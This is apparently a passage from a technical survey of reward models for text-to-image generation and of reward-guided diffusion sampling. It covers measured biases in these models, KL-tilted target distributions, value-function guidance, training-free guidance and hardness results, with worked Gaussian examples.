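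Training on preferences can make a model worse at checking whether an image matches its prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that widely used reward models do poorly on counting and on relations between objects, and that training on preferences erodes these skills in strong vision-language models. To counter this, the paper adds training pairs with the same image but different prompts, so only the match to the text can decide between them. Using the resulting model to pick the best of several images raised GenEval results by an average of 4.0 percent, and using it as the reward in fine-tuning raised them by 5.5 percent. It outperformed HPSv3, which had six times as many preference pairs. The Arena project separately scores whether requested content is present and whether unwanted content is absent.

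### Measured biases

A bias here is a feature that raises the reward even though nobody asked for it and it doesn't make the picture better.

**Style and color.** Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested images that were meant to be ugly or unsettling, as some art is. Reward models penalized them even when they matched the prompt perfectly. On color, *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of pictures, finds that HPSv2 favors bright, vivid, detailed images and PickScore favors dim, muted, simple ones. Ma and colleagues saw the opposite with PickScore, as repeatedly selecting images by its score made colors too saturated. Both observations rest largely on looking at examples, and *Follow-Your-Preference* also found that the effect varied with the generator, so it isn't safe to assume that PickScore favors muted colors in general.

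If a longer prompt only added the same amount to every image's reward, that amount would cancel when comparing images that share a prompt, and could distort only comparisons between prompts. There is little direct evidence of how prompt length affects reward models. *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found a near-zero correlation (about −0.07) between prompt length and quality scores for Midjourney images.

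For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. When the researchers compared only the real faces, people tended to give a higher rank to the one they found more attractive, even when told to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

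They then edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 faces and scored the results. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation with reward for four of the five preference models they tested:

| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

ImageReward gave its annotators instructions about prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, while Pick-a-Pic asked users which image they personally preferred. This difference in instructions may explain ImageReward's lower correlation, though the base networks and annotators also differ.

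The correlations were smaller for ordinary generated portraits. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3's correlation was 0.33. Mannering and colleagues reduced it to 0.09 by adding a correction proportional to each face's predicted attractiveness, which they calibrated separately for each generator. The correction can only remove a bias that someone has already identified and can measure.

**Race and gender.** Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even with prompts such as "dishonest", so the ranking doesn't simply reflect an association between White people and flattering descriptions. When the prompts were occupations, reward models tended to score men higher for male-dominated jobs and women higher for female-dominated ones. The images also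 differ in small details such as earrings, which could affect the scores, but the pattern appeared across several datasets.

These differences are large enough to change what a generator produces. When the researchers adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPS score, using prompts that didn't mention race, 89 percent of the images that had shown non-White people were then classified as showing White people. *From Preferences to Prejudice (2025)* examines gender and ethnicity biases in both the preference datasets and the reward models trained on them, so at least part of the problem probably starts with the human choices.

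### When people disagree

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness or indecision, which more votes can average out. Other disagreement reflects differences between groups. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found differences by age, gender and ethnicity in how people judged the safety of generated images, and Black raters disagreed systematically with raters from other groups. *Back to the Communities* (2025) asked people from several countries about pictures of their own cultures. Agreement was high in the Irish and Pakistani groups, each made up of women of similar age, and low on some questions in the South Korean group, possibly because its members differed in age. These studies suggest that some disagreement is more than noise, but they concern safety and cultural portrayal, so they don't show how far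 groups differ in taste.

Dataset builders often remove disagreement. HPSv3's annotators had to match a reference set made by 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The researchers then kept only pairs with strong agreement for training (the paper gives the cutoff as 90 percent in one place and 95 percent in another). This produces cleaner labels but leaves out many of the pairs that would show where tastes differ.

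Suppose two equally large groups want opposite styles. One likes minimal pictures and the other likes ornate ones, and both find an in-between style acceptable. Their true rewards might be:

| Style | Group 1 | Group 2 | One score fitted to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| In-between | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Ornate | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The minimal and ornate styles each win half of their comparisons with each other, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores. Against minimal, the in-between style wins 27 percent of the time in group 1 and 88 percent in group 2. The average is 57.5 percent, so the model scores the in-between style 0.30 higher than minimal. Comparisons with ornate give the same result.

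A sampler strongly guided by this reward will produce in-between pictures for everyone, although each person would choose their own group's style over them 73 percent of the time. If the in-between style were worth only 1 to each group, its fitted score would fall to −0.30. The sampler would then avoid that style, without favoring either minimal or ornate for anyone.

Unequal groups create a different problem. If only the minimal and ornate styles are available and group 1 makes up 60 percent of people, minimal wins 59 percent of comparisons and its reward is 0.37 higher than ornate's. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred minimal. Giving everyone minimal pictures would be reasonable then, but here it gives 40 percent of people the style they like least.

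When HPSv3 predicts a wide spread for an image's score, the predicted probability that people prefer that image to another can move toward 50 percent, but the spread doesn't show who prefers which image.

### One reward per person

The natural reply is to give each person a separate reward, r_u(x, c) for user u. A simple version keeps several shared scores s_1, s_2 and so on, and learns only how much weight each user gives them:

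r_u(x, c) = w_1 s_1(x, c) + w_2 s_2(x, c) + …

The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, but it now only has to fit one person's choices. In the example above, one score for minimal style and another for ornate style would be enough to separate the two groups. Learning a few weights also takes far fewer choices than training a whole network.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personalized rewards to Pick-a-Pic, which records which user made each choice. To check whether the method can recover a known preference, one experiment replaces the real choices with labels from an artificial weighted reward, fits the weights on 100 pairs, and tests them on another 100. Another experiment uses the real choices of the 631 users with the most pairs and holds out 50 pairs per user for testing.

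With 631 users, the test can measure the average benefit precisely, but its estimates for individual users are much less precise. If a personalized reward is right 70 percent of the time for one user, measuring its accuracy on 50 test pairs gives a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The 631 users are also unusually active and make up roughly one in seven of the users in the original training data, whereas a new user of an image generator has no history to learn from.

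Weights also can't supply what the shared scores lack. If every score penalizes deliberately ugly art, as Guo and colleagues found, a user who wants it could at best reverse a score's sign, which would reward accidental ugliness too. And nobody can predict a person's choices perfectly if that person would choose differently on another day. Measuring this limit would require showing the same people the same pairs twice, because agreement between people depends on both stable differences in taste and each person's inconsistency.

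## The distribution that reward guidance aims at

A reward model ranks finished images, but a sampler also needs to know how far to pursue a high score. With no limit, the biases just described would dominate the picture. The usual compromise keeps the base model's distribution and reweights it:

p*(x | c) = p(x | c) exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Here Z(c), the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's images for prompt c, makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward strength β sets how strongly the weight favors high-reward images, with smaller values favoring them more. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat this tilted distribution as the common target of the sampling-time methods they review.

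A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two images by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Suppose the reward follows the Bradley-Terry model, the base model makes images A and B equally often, and 73 percent of people prefer A. At β = 1, the target then produces A in 73 percent of the cases where it produces one of the two. The lack of a common zero point across prompts doesn't affect the target, because Z(c) absorbs any constant added to a prompt's rewards.

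(Notation varies. Uehara and colleagues write α for β. Other papers use λ, which means β in some of them and 1/β in others.)

### A trade between reward and distance

The exponential weight comes from an optimization problem. Among all distributions q, find the one that maximizes

(average reward under q) − β KL(q ‖ p)

The KL term charges q for moving away from the base model. To solve the problem, take the logarithm of the definition of p*, which gives r = β log(p*/p) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

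β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so p* is the unique maximizer.

For example, let the base model produce numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and let the reward be the number itself, r(x) = x. At β = 0.5 the target is proportional to

exp(−x²/2) exp(2x) ∝ exp(−(x − 2)²/2)

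which is N(2,1). The mean reward rises from 0 to 2, and the KL divergence is 2²/2 = 2 nats. The objective is therefore 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, compared with 0 for the base model. A shift to 1 or to 3 would give only 0.75.

In this example, the mean reward is 1/β and the KL divergence from the base distribution is 1/(2β²) nats. Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the mean reward to 4 but quadruples the divergence to 8 nats.

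Replacing KL divergence with another distance changes the target distribution. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, compare KL with a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far each output moves. Their base distribution has two equal peaks at −2 and +2, and the reward is highest at +2. The KL target keeps both peaks roughly in place and reduces the left peak's share of outputs to about 11 percent. The Wasserstein target moves every output halfway toward +2, so half of the outputs land near 0, where the base model rarely produces anything. For images, the result might be a blend of two pictures that looks like neither. KL avoids this because it can only make existing outputs more or less common.

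### The value function

The target describes finished images, but a sampler has to act on noisy ones. The value function connects them:

V_t(x_t) = β log E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t]

The average is over the finished images that x_t could become under the base model, weighted by their probability. The formulas omit the prompt c for brevity. For a finished image, V_0 is the reward. At pure noise, x_t carries almost no information about x_0, so V_T is nearly constant.

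The value function is higher than the average reward. Suppose a noisy pixel has a 10 percent chance of ending white, with reward 1, and otherwise ends black, with reward 0. The average reward is 0.1, but at β = 0.25 the value is 0.46. The higher value is appropriate because the target would make that pixel white 86 percent of the time. As β grows, the value approaches the average reward, and as β shrinks, it approaches the best reward still possible.

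The exact guided score follows in two lines. Adding noise to the target gives

p*_t(x_t) = ∫ p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) p(x_t | x_0) dx_0 / Z = p_t(x_t) exp(V_t(x_t)/β) / Z

and the gradient of its logarithm is

∇ log p*_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇V_t(x_t)/β

The correct guidance term is the gradient of the value function divided by β. Adding it to the original model's score gives the score of the noised target distribution, whereas the score that classifier-free guidance uses does not belong to any noised distribution. Both the stochastic and the deterministic sampler therefore produce the target if the scores are exact and the steps are small.

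In the Gaussian example, x_0 given x_t is Gaussian with mean α_t x_t and variance σ_t², so V_t = α_t x_t + σ_t². Its gradient is α_t, and the guided score is −x_t + 2α_t. This is the score of N(2α_t, 1), which is what N(2, 1) becomes after noising. Strictly, sampling should also start from N(2α_T, 1) instead of N(0, 1). With the 2020 paper's settings, that mean is about 0.01, so the difference hardly matters.

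For the stochastic sampler, Uehara and colleagues also give an exact rule for each step:

p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp((V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t))/β)

Multiplying these factors along a whole run cancels every intermediate value and leaves exp((r(x_0) − V_T(x_T))/β), the required weight on the finished image. With small steps, the rule amounts to shifting the mean as in classifier guidance, with ∇V_t/β as the gradient. The rule also works when the base sampler already uses classifier-free guidance. In that case p is the distribution the guided sampler produces, V_t has to average over that sampler's outputs, and the starting noise needs reweighting if V_T is not constant.

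Probability theorists have long known this construction as Doob's h-transform, where h is exp(V_t/β). (The continuous-time theorem in Uehara and colleagues' tutorial prints the gradient of log v_t, but their v_t is already a logarithm.)

### Why the value has to be estimated

Computing V_t exactly would require the reward of every image that x_t could become. Averaging exp(r/β) over a few completed runs gives a poor estimate, because rare images with high rewards dominate the average. In the Gaussian example at pure noise, estimating this average to within 10 percent takes about 5,400 completed runs at β = 0.5 and about 890 million at β = 0.25. Estimation gets easier as the noise falls, but a sampler needs the gradient of V_t at every step.

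A network can learn the correction instead. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a training objective that makes the network converge to the exact guidance, but only with unlimited data and network capacity.

A general, fast and exact method of sampling from the target is very unlikely to exist. Moitra and colleagues describe their earlier proof that for some base distributions, sampling from the target is computationally intractable even approximately, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. The proof uses a simple reward that falls off quadratically along a single direction. Linear rewards like the one in the Gaussian example are tractable, and the 2026 paper extends this to convex rewards that depend on only a few directions. The hardness proof concerns the worst case,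 so it doesn't show that a particular image model is hard to guide.

Practical methods therefore approximate V_t. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) show in *Are we really tilting?* that estimating V_t from a few samples can cause over-optimization even in Gaussian examples, where the reward has no flaws to exploit.

### What classifier guidance leaves out

Classifier guidance at scale s looks like a special case. Set r/β = s log p(y | x), and the weight exp(r/β) becomes p(y | x)^s, which is the tilted distribution that Dhariwal and Nichol had in mind. The exact guidance term is then

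∇ log E[p(y | x_0)^s | x_t]

A classifier trained on noisy images learns p(y | x_t), which is the plain average E[p(y | x_0) | x_t]. Scaling its gradient by s gives

∇ log (E[p(y | x_0) | x_t])^s

The exact method raises each finished image's probability to the power s and then averages, while the scaled classifier averages first and then raises the result to the power s. The two methods agree at s = 1 and generally differ at any other scale.

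Suppose one noisy image is equally likely to become an image with class probability 0.9 or one with 0.1, while a second will certainly become an image with class probability 0.5. A perfect noisy classifier gives both 0.5, so scaling cannot separate them. At s = 10, the exact average is 0.174 for the first and 0.001 for the second. The exact method therefore gives the first about 180 times as much weight, because it can still become a clear example of the class.

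Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, derive the missing term:

log E[p(y | x_0)^s | x_t] = s log p(y | x_t) + (s − 1) R_s

R_s is a Rényi divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. Here it measures how much the label changes the forecast of the finished image. It is zero for the second noisy image, because the label adds no information. The gradient of R_s pushes samples toward places where the label still matters. Moufad and colleagues describe this as a repulsive force that preserves diversity.

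They also prove that this gradient shrinks in proportion to the noise variance as the noise goes to zero. Ordinary guidance is therefore nearly exact at the end of sampling but can be badly wrong earlier, which fits Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' finding that guidance is harmful at high noise. Moufad and colleagues' sampler first makes an image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds a small amount of noise and removes it with strong guidance. They report substantial improvements over standard guidance on images and audio.

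### Conditioning, maximizing and keeping the best

Three other procedures are easy to mistake for sampling from the reward-tilted target. The Gaussian example allows a fair comparison, because most of them can be set to the same mean reward of 2:

| Procedure | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tilt, β = 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Best of 27 samples | 2 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
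| Sampling given x > 1.57 | 2 | 2.84 | 0.38 |
| Maximizing the reward outright | no limit | no limit | none |

The tilted distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the original of any distribution with the same mean reward, because it solves the optimization problem. In this example, it also keeps all of the original spread.

Sampling given a condition is the special case in which the reward is log p(y | x) and β = 1. A strict condition such as x > 1.57 corresponds to a reward of 0 where the condition holds and minus infinity where it doesn't. This reward excludes every output below the threshold and treats all the others alike, however far above it they are. A preference reward has no such threshold, so the tilted distribution still includes some outputs with low rewards.

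As β goes to zero, the objective reduces to maximizing the reward. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* that if the base model can make one image with a higher reward than any other, the target shrinks to that image. In the Gaussian example, no output has the highest reward, so the samples would diverge to infinity.

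Best-of-n sampling, which draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest reward, uses only the ranking of the rewards. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyze a base model that produces two well-separated kinds of output equally often, where one kind has a reward higher by R. The tilt produces the better kind with probability 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)), while best-of-n produces it with probability 1 − 2^(−n). If R/β is 0.01, the tilt produces the better kind 50.2 percent of the time, but the best of four samples is the better kind 94 percent of the time. Best-of-n therefore turns tiny differences in reward, which may be errors in the reward model, into strong preferences. Picking one of the n samples at random with weights exp(r/β) instead approaches the tilt as n grows, and resampling methods apply the same weighting during denoising.

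### One target for sampling and fine-tuning

*Reward Score Matching* (2026), which puts several reward-based fine-tuning methods into one framework, identifies ∇V_t/β as the ideal correction to the base model's score. A sampler can add this correction at each step, or training can build it into the network's weights.

Fine-tuning often penalizes the KL divergence of each denoising step rather than of the finished image. The two penalties have the same optimum if the finished image is independent of the starting noise. The ideal tilted sampler changes how often each image appears but not the mix of denoising paths that lead to it, so the KL divergences of the steps add up to exactly the KL divergence of the finished images.

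Keeping the best of 27 samples takes 27 runs of the model for every image requested, whereas a fine-tuned model needs one. But fine-tuning first requires access to the weights and a training run, and usually another training run whenever the reward changes, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

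Sampling-time methods miss the target because of poor value estimates, too few samples or large steps, while fine-tuning misses it because training stops early or the network can't represent the correction. Some fine-tuning methods also leave out the KL penalty, so they aim for the maximum reward instead of the tilted distribution.

Uehara and colleagues recommend sampling-time methods even for models that have already been fine-tuned. If both stages use the same reward, the weights from the two stages multiply. Two stages at β = 0.5 therefore act like one at β = 0.25. In the Gaussian example, the result is 8 nats from the original model, compared with 2 for a single stage at β = 0.5.

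### What the target cannot fix

The tilt multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an output with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Diffusion models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities cause a similar problem. If correct images of a scene are a million times rarer than wrong ones, their reward must be higher by 13.8β to make the two equally common. Even with that reward, a sampling-time method still has to find the correct images.

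The target distribution may also not exist. If r(x) = x² in the Gaussian example, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite when β ≤ 2. A reward with an upper bound avoids this problem.

The more serious limit is that the formula does not correct errors in r. Suppose a reward model scores oversaturated images 0.5 too high, and 20 percent of the base model's images are oversaturated. If the rewards are otherwise equal, that share rises in the target distribution to 29 percent at β = 1 and to 97 percent at β = 0.1. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the base model already makes such images often. Even a model that produced only the base model's oversaturated images would have a KL divergence of just 1.6 nats from the base model, less than that of the modest shift in the Gaussian example.

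## Steering with the gradient of a reward

The exact guidance term is ∇V_t/β, where V_t is the value function, but nobody can compute it for a real image model. Most methods that follow a reward's gradient replace V_t with something easier to compute, the reward model's score for the predicted clean image.

### The standard algorithm

Each denoising step becomes:

1. Run the diffusion model on x_t and compute the predicted clean image x̂_0.
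2. Compute the reward r(x̂_0, c).
3. Backpropagate through the reward model and then through the diffusion model, to get the gradient g of the reward with respect to x_t.
4. Add g/β to the score and take the sampler's usual step.

(A latent diffusion model also needs its decoder between steps 1 and 2, because the reward model expects pixels.)

The reward model needs no further training, so the literature calls this training-free guidance. Backpropagating through the diffusion model in step 3 is expensive, but it does something useful. By the chain rule,

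g = (α_t / σ_t²) Σ_t ∇r(x̂_0)

where Σ_t is the covariance of the finished images that x_t could still become. If the pose of a dog is settled but the color of its coat is not, the gradient mostly changes the coat.

### From damaged photographs to any reward

The method began with image repair. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes a damaged picture y and the known operation A that damaged it, such as blurring or shrinking. The reward is minus the squared error ‖A(x̂_0) − y‖², so guidance pushes toward a clean picture that would look like y after the same damage. Universal guidance, by Bansal and colleagues, extended the approach to classifiers and other networks. It also optimizes x̂_0 directly at each step and repeats steps by adding noise back and denoising again, which is called recurrence.

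Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *TFG*, showed that five such methods are special cases of one algorithm with different settings. Their own method, also called TFG, searches over all the settings. They compared everything on 16 tasks, some of which appear here:

| Task | Measure | DPS | Universal guidance | TFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing blur | LPIPS | 0.390 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Enlarging small pictures | LPIPS | 0.420 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
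| CIFAR-10 class | Accuracy | 50.1% | 45.9% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet class | Accuracy | 38.8% | 25.5% | 40.9% |
| Gender and hair color of a face | Accuracy | 73.0% | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| One of 525 bird species | Accuracy | 0.00% | 1.07% | 1.27% |

(LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so lower is better.)

TFG improved on the best earlier method by 8.5 percent on average. The differences between the earlier methods are harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues turned recurrence off for the main comparison. This removed a central part of universal guidance and made another method, FreeDoM, formally identical to DPS. Yet FreeDoM reached only 34.8 percent on CIFAR-10, while DPS reached 50.1 percent. That gap must come from how strongly each method applied the gradient and when, so some of the apparent differences between algorithms are due to their settings.

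The absolute numbers are poor. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images reaches 85 percent accuracy. Recurrence with four passes per step closed most of that gap, raising TFG's accuracy from 52.0 to 77.1 percent and lowering its FID from 91.7 to 73.9, but it took four times the computation. On the bird species, TFG's accuracy was still only 2.24 percent.

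Guidance produced some rare combinations of attributes. Blond men make up 1 percent of the face dataset, and TFG produced them in 46.7 percent of attempts, compared with 92.2 percent for women with other hair colors. But when steering molecules toward a given polarizability, DPS had an average error of 51,170, compared with 3.90 for TFG, and some of the DPS runs had evidently diverged.

### The reward of an average

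The algorithm replaces an average over finished images with the reward of one average image. This does no harm when the reward is linear. In the earlier example with base N(0,1) and r(x) = x, the substitute has exactly the right gradient.

Now keep the base N(0,1) but let r(x) = −(x − 2)²/2, which is highest at 2. Given x_t, the finished output follows a bell curve with mean α_t x_t and variance σ_t². Averaging exp(r/β) over that curve gives, apart from a constant,

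V_t = −(α_t x_t − 2)² / (2(1 + σ_t²/β))

while the substitute is

r(x̂_0) = −(α_t x_t − 2)² / 2

The substitute's gradient is therefore too large by a factor of 1 + σ_t²/β, which is 10 when β = 0.1 and σ_t² = 0.9. The exact gradient is smaller because x_t does not yet determine the output, and later steps can still bring the output close to 2. The factor falls to 1 as the noise vanishes.

Both samplers' equations can be solved exactly for this example. With β = 0.1 and very small steps, they give:

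| | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted target | 1.82 | 0.30 | −0.062 | 2.4 |
| Substitute, stochastic sampler | 2.00 | 0.22 | −0.025 | 3.0 |
| Substitute, deterministic sampler | 2.31 | 0.007 | −0.049 | 7.2 |

The deterministic sampler puts nearly every output at the same point, beyond the reward's peak. At high noise, the guidance pulls α_t x_t toward 2, and so pulls x_t toward 2/α_t, which is much larger. The sampler only partly corrects this overshoot before the run ends. The reward model doesn't cause the overshoot, since the reward here is exactly what we want.

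A base with two separate modes shows a different failure. Take the pixel that is always black (−1) or white (+1), and a reward model that gives white 1 and black 0. What it gives gray should not matter, because the base model never makes gray. Suppose it dislikes gray, with

r(x) = (1 + x)/2 − 2(1 − x²)

so that gray scores −1.5. The exact value function depends only on the chance of ending white, so exact guidance always pushes toward white. The substitute follows the slope of r at x̂_0, which is negative whenever x̂_0 is below −0.125. A pixel that leans black is pushed further toward black, the color with the lower reward.

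For a prompt that allows a dog to face either way, the predicted clean image at high noise may be a blur with two faint heads. A reward model trained on finished pictures has rarely seen such images, and Ye and colleagues give this as the reason for unstable gradients. *ExpertGen* (2025) says the optimization schemes in this literature are complicated because they have to compensate for these gradients.

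### Attempts at repair without training

One idea is to average the reward over several noisy copies of x̂_0. This would help if the finished images formed a single cluster around their average, but with two modes the copies are mostly gray too. Ye and colleagues found that using one, two or four copies made little difference (accuracy was 65.8, 65.2 and 64.9 percent in one test), so any benefit comes from the added randomness rather than a better estimate of the average. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) omits this smoothing on the grounds that recurrence already averages over random noise.

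A second approach improves x̂_0 itself. Most models predict the noise, and converting that prediction into a clean image multiplies its error by σ_t/α_t, which is about 10 at α_t = 0.1. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, compared such models with ones that predict the clean image directly. In tests on bird species and style transfer, the direct models kept guided samples closest to realistic images. Direct prediction avoids amplifying the network's error, but even a perfect prediction is still an average, so the results in both examples above would not change.

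Ye and colleagues also found that guidance worked best when its strength rose as the noise fell. That fits the Gaussian example, where the substitute is worst at the start. But this schedule makes guidance weakest in the early steps, which decide the composition, and Lee and Lee argue that guidance has to act from those steps to be effective.

### What the hardness proof rules out

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that no method can eliminate the approximation error quickly in every case. They consider the problem DPS was built for, which is sampling from p(x | y) when y is a noisy linear measurement of the image x. This is the tilted distribution with r/β = log p(y | x).

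The proof uses a one-way function f from cryptography, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Each "image" in the diffusion model's base distribution is a random bit string s followed by f(s). Such images are easy to generate by drawing s and computing f(s). But generating an image with a given second half requires finding an s that f maps to it, which means inverting f.

The hard part of the proof is showing that a network of reasonable size can learn this distribution's scores at every noise level. Gupta and colleagues encode each bit of f(s) by slightly shifting a set of closely spaced allowed values. Moderate noise blurs these values together and erases the bit, so the scores are simple at high noise. At low noise, the nearest s is easy to identify, so the scores are also simple.

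If one-way functions exist, as nearly all cryptography assumes, then sampling from p(x | y) for this model takes more than polynomial time in the size of the image, even if a fair amount of error is allowed. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, the sampling time also grows exponentially with the number of measurements. In that case, hardly any method can do better than rejection sampling, which generates ordinary images until one fits the measurements. If one image in ten fits each measurement and the measurements are independent, fitting five of them takes about 100,000 attempts and fitting twenty takes about 10²⁰.

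The result also applies to running many particles and to training a network to provide the guidance. A network that supplied exact guidance for this base model would make sampling fast, so finding one must be slow.

Like Moitra and colleagues' proof, this one concerns only the worst case. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people use approximate methods every day with decent results, and conclude that a theory of when these methods work must make assumptions about the data. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) guarantees asymptotic correctness for linear measurements. The two results are compatible because a method can be correct in the limit without approaching it quickly. Worst-case hardness also doesn't explain the standard algorithm's errors on easy problems. In the Gaussian example, exact guidance is a one-line formula, but the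 substitute still misses it by a factor of 10.

### Rewards that can read noisy images

The main solution is to train the reward model to score x_t directly, although the method is then no longer training-free. This removes the need to score a blurry average. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images for the same reason.

This cures only one of the two failures. In the black-and-white example, a model that learns the average reward of the finished pixels gets (1 + x̂_0)/2, which pushes toward white everywhere, as it should. In the Gaussian example, the average reward is

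−(α_t x_t − 2)²/2 − σ_t²/2

and its gradient is identical to the substitute's, so the pull is still 10 times too strong. Removing that error requires averaging exp(r/β), as Lu and colleagues' training objective does. The three models below learn from comparisons between pairs of noisy images, which doesn't give this average either.

**PC-Diffusion** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier S(x_t), with values between 0 and 1, on Pick-a-Pic's preference pairs and leaves Stable Diffusion 1.5 frozen. The loss compares how much log S rises over one denoising step for the preferred image and for the rejected one. Over a whole run, these rises add up to the difference in log S between the finished image and the starting noise. During sampling, each step adds γ_S σ_t² ∇log S(x_t), where σ_t² here is the variance of the sampler's fresh noise. If S falls, the sampler backs up and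 tries again, up to five times.

On one set of prompts, the guided images beat those of the plain model in 83 percent of comparisons according to HPSv2 and 62 percent according to PickScore. Results were mixed against three versions of the model fine-tuned on preferences. PC-Diffusion beat the DPO version on most measures, but according to HPSv2 it won only 41 to 43 percent of comparisons with the KTO version. All the scoring was automatic, and PickScore was trained on the same dataset as the classifier.

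The theory also doesn't match the practice well. Wang and colleagues define their target as the base distribution multiplied by S, which corresponds to γ_S = 1, but they set γ_S to 25,000. This is equivalent to raising S to the power 25,000 at each noise level, by the identity from classifier guidance. Either the classifier's gradients are extremely weak or the sampler's actual target is quite different from the stated one.

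**The Diffusion-based Reward Model.** A diffusion model has already learned to process noisy images, so its internal features are a natural starting point for a reward. In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the last three layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and added a small scoring network. They trained the whole model on 1.4 million preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the same noise level for both images in a pair.

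On HPSv3's test set, DRM correctly predicted 74.0 percent of choices between clean images. The 7-billion-parameter HPSv3 reached 76.9 percent, and a 2-billion-parameter version, about the same size as DRM, reached 66.3 percent. DRM's accuracy was still 73.0 percent at half of the maximum noise level and 65.1 percent at three quarters. Pretraining clearly matters, since in a lower-resolution comparison the same network reached 71.9 percent when it started from the diffusion model's weights and 59.3 percent when it started from random ones. During sampling, Zhang and colleagues use DRM's scores to choose among candidates, an approach the next section covers, rather than following its gradient.

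*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the image generator unchanged and adds 32 learned vectors, called registers, that read the generator's internal features as it runs without altering them. A small network turns the registers into a score. The network learns to reproduce the rankings of HPSv3 and ImageReward on images with added noise, so it inherits any biases those models have.

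With noise at 80 percent of the maximum, the registers matched human choices 68.3 percent of the time, averaged over four test sets. The best earlier model of this kind reached 66.5 percent. On the clean images, HPSv3 reached 74.8 percent and ImageReward 65.3 percent, so enough of the picture survives at that noise level for a usable judgment.

Feng and colleagues then used the gradient to steer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium:

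| Method | HPSv3 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| No reward guidance | 8.55 | 1.183 |
| Registers, aiming at HPSv3 | 10.70 | 1.347 |
| Registers, aiming at ImageReward | 10.12 | 1.465 |
| Same-sized push along the classifier-free direction | 8.50 | 1.214 |

The last row is a control in which a push of the same size in the direction of classifier-free guidance left HPSv3 roughly unchanged, so the improvement comes from the direction the registers supply. Two automatic measures of image quality that were not used in the guidance also rose slightly. The experiment included no human judgments, so it shows that the method raises the scores it imitates, but not whether people like the pictures more.

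The sampler rescales every gradient to a set fraction of the denoising step, 30 percent early in the run and 5 percent in the middle. This keeps a badly scaled gradient from ruining the image, but the result no longer corresponds to any single β. The exact gradient shrinks once the important features of the image are settled, whereas the rescaled one stays at its scheduled fraction of the step until the schedule turns it off.

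### Optimizing the starting noise instead

With a deterministic sampler, the finished image is a function of the starting noise, x_0 = G(x_T). One can therefore generate a complete image, score it, backpropagate through the entire sampling run, adjust x_T to raise the score, and repeat. ReNO (2024) does this with one-step generators, which keeps the backpropagation short. The reward model is applied only to finished images, which avoids the problem of scoring an average.

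Optimizing the noise instead causes a loss of variety. In the Gaussian example, running the optimizer to the end takes every starting point to 2. A penalty for improbable noise moves the result to 1.82, the center of the tilted target, but all the outputs are still identical. Stopping early preserves some variety, and the amount depends on the step size and the number of updates. For images, the simplest penalty is also risky because it favors noise near zero, and Pfrommer and colleagues got flat or striped pictures from such noise.

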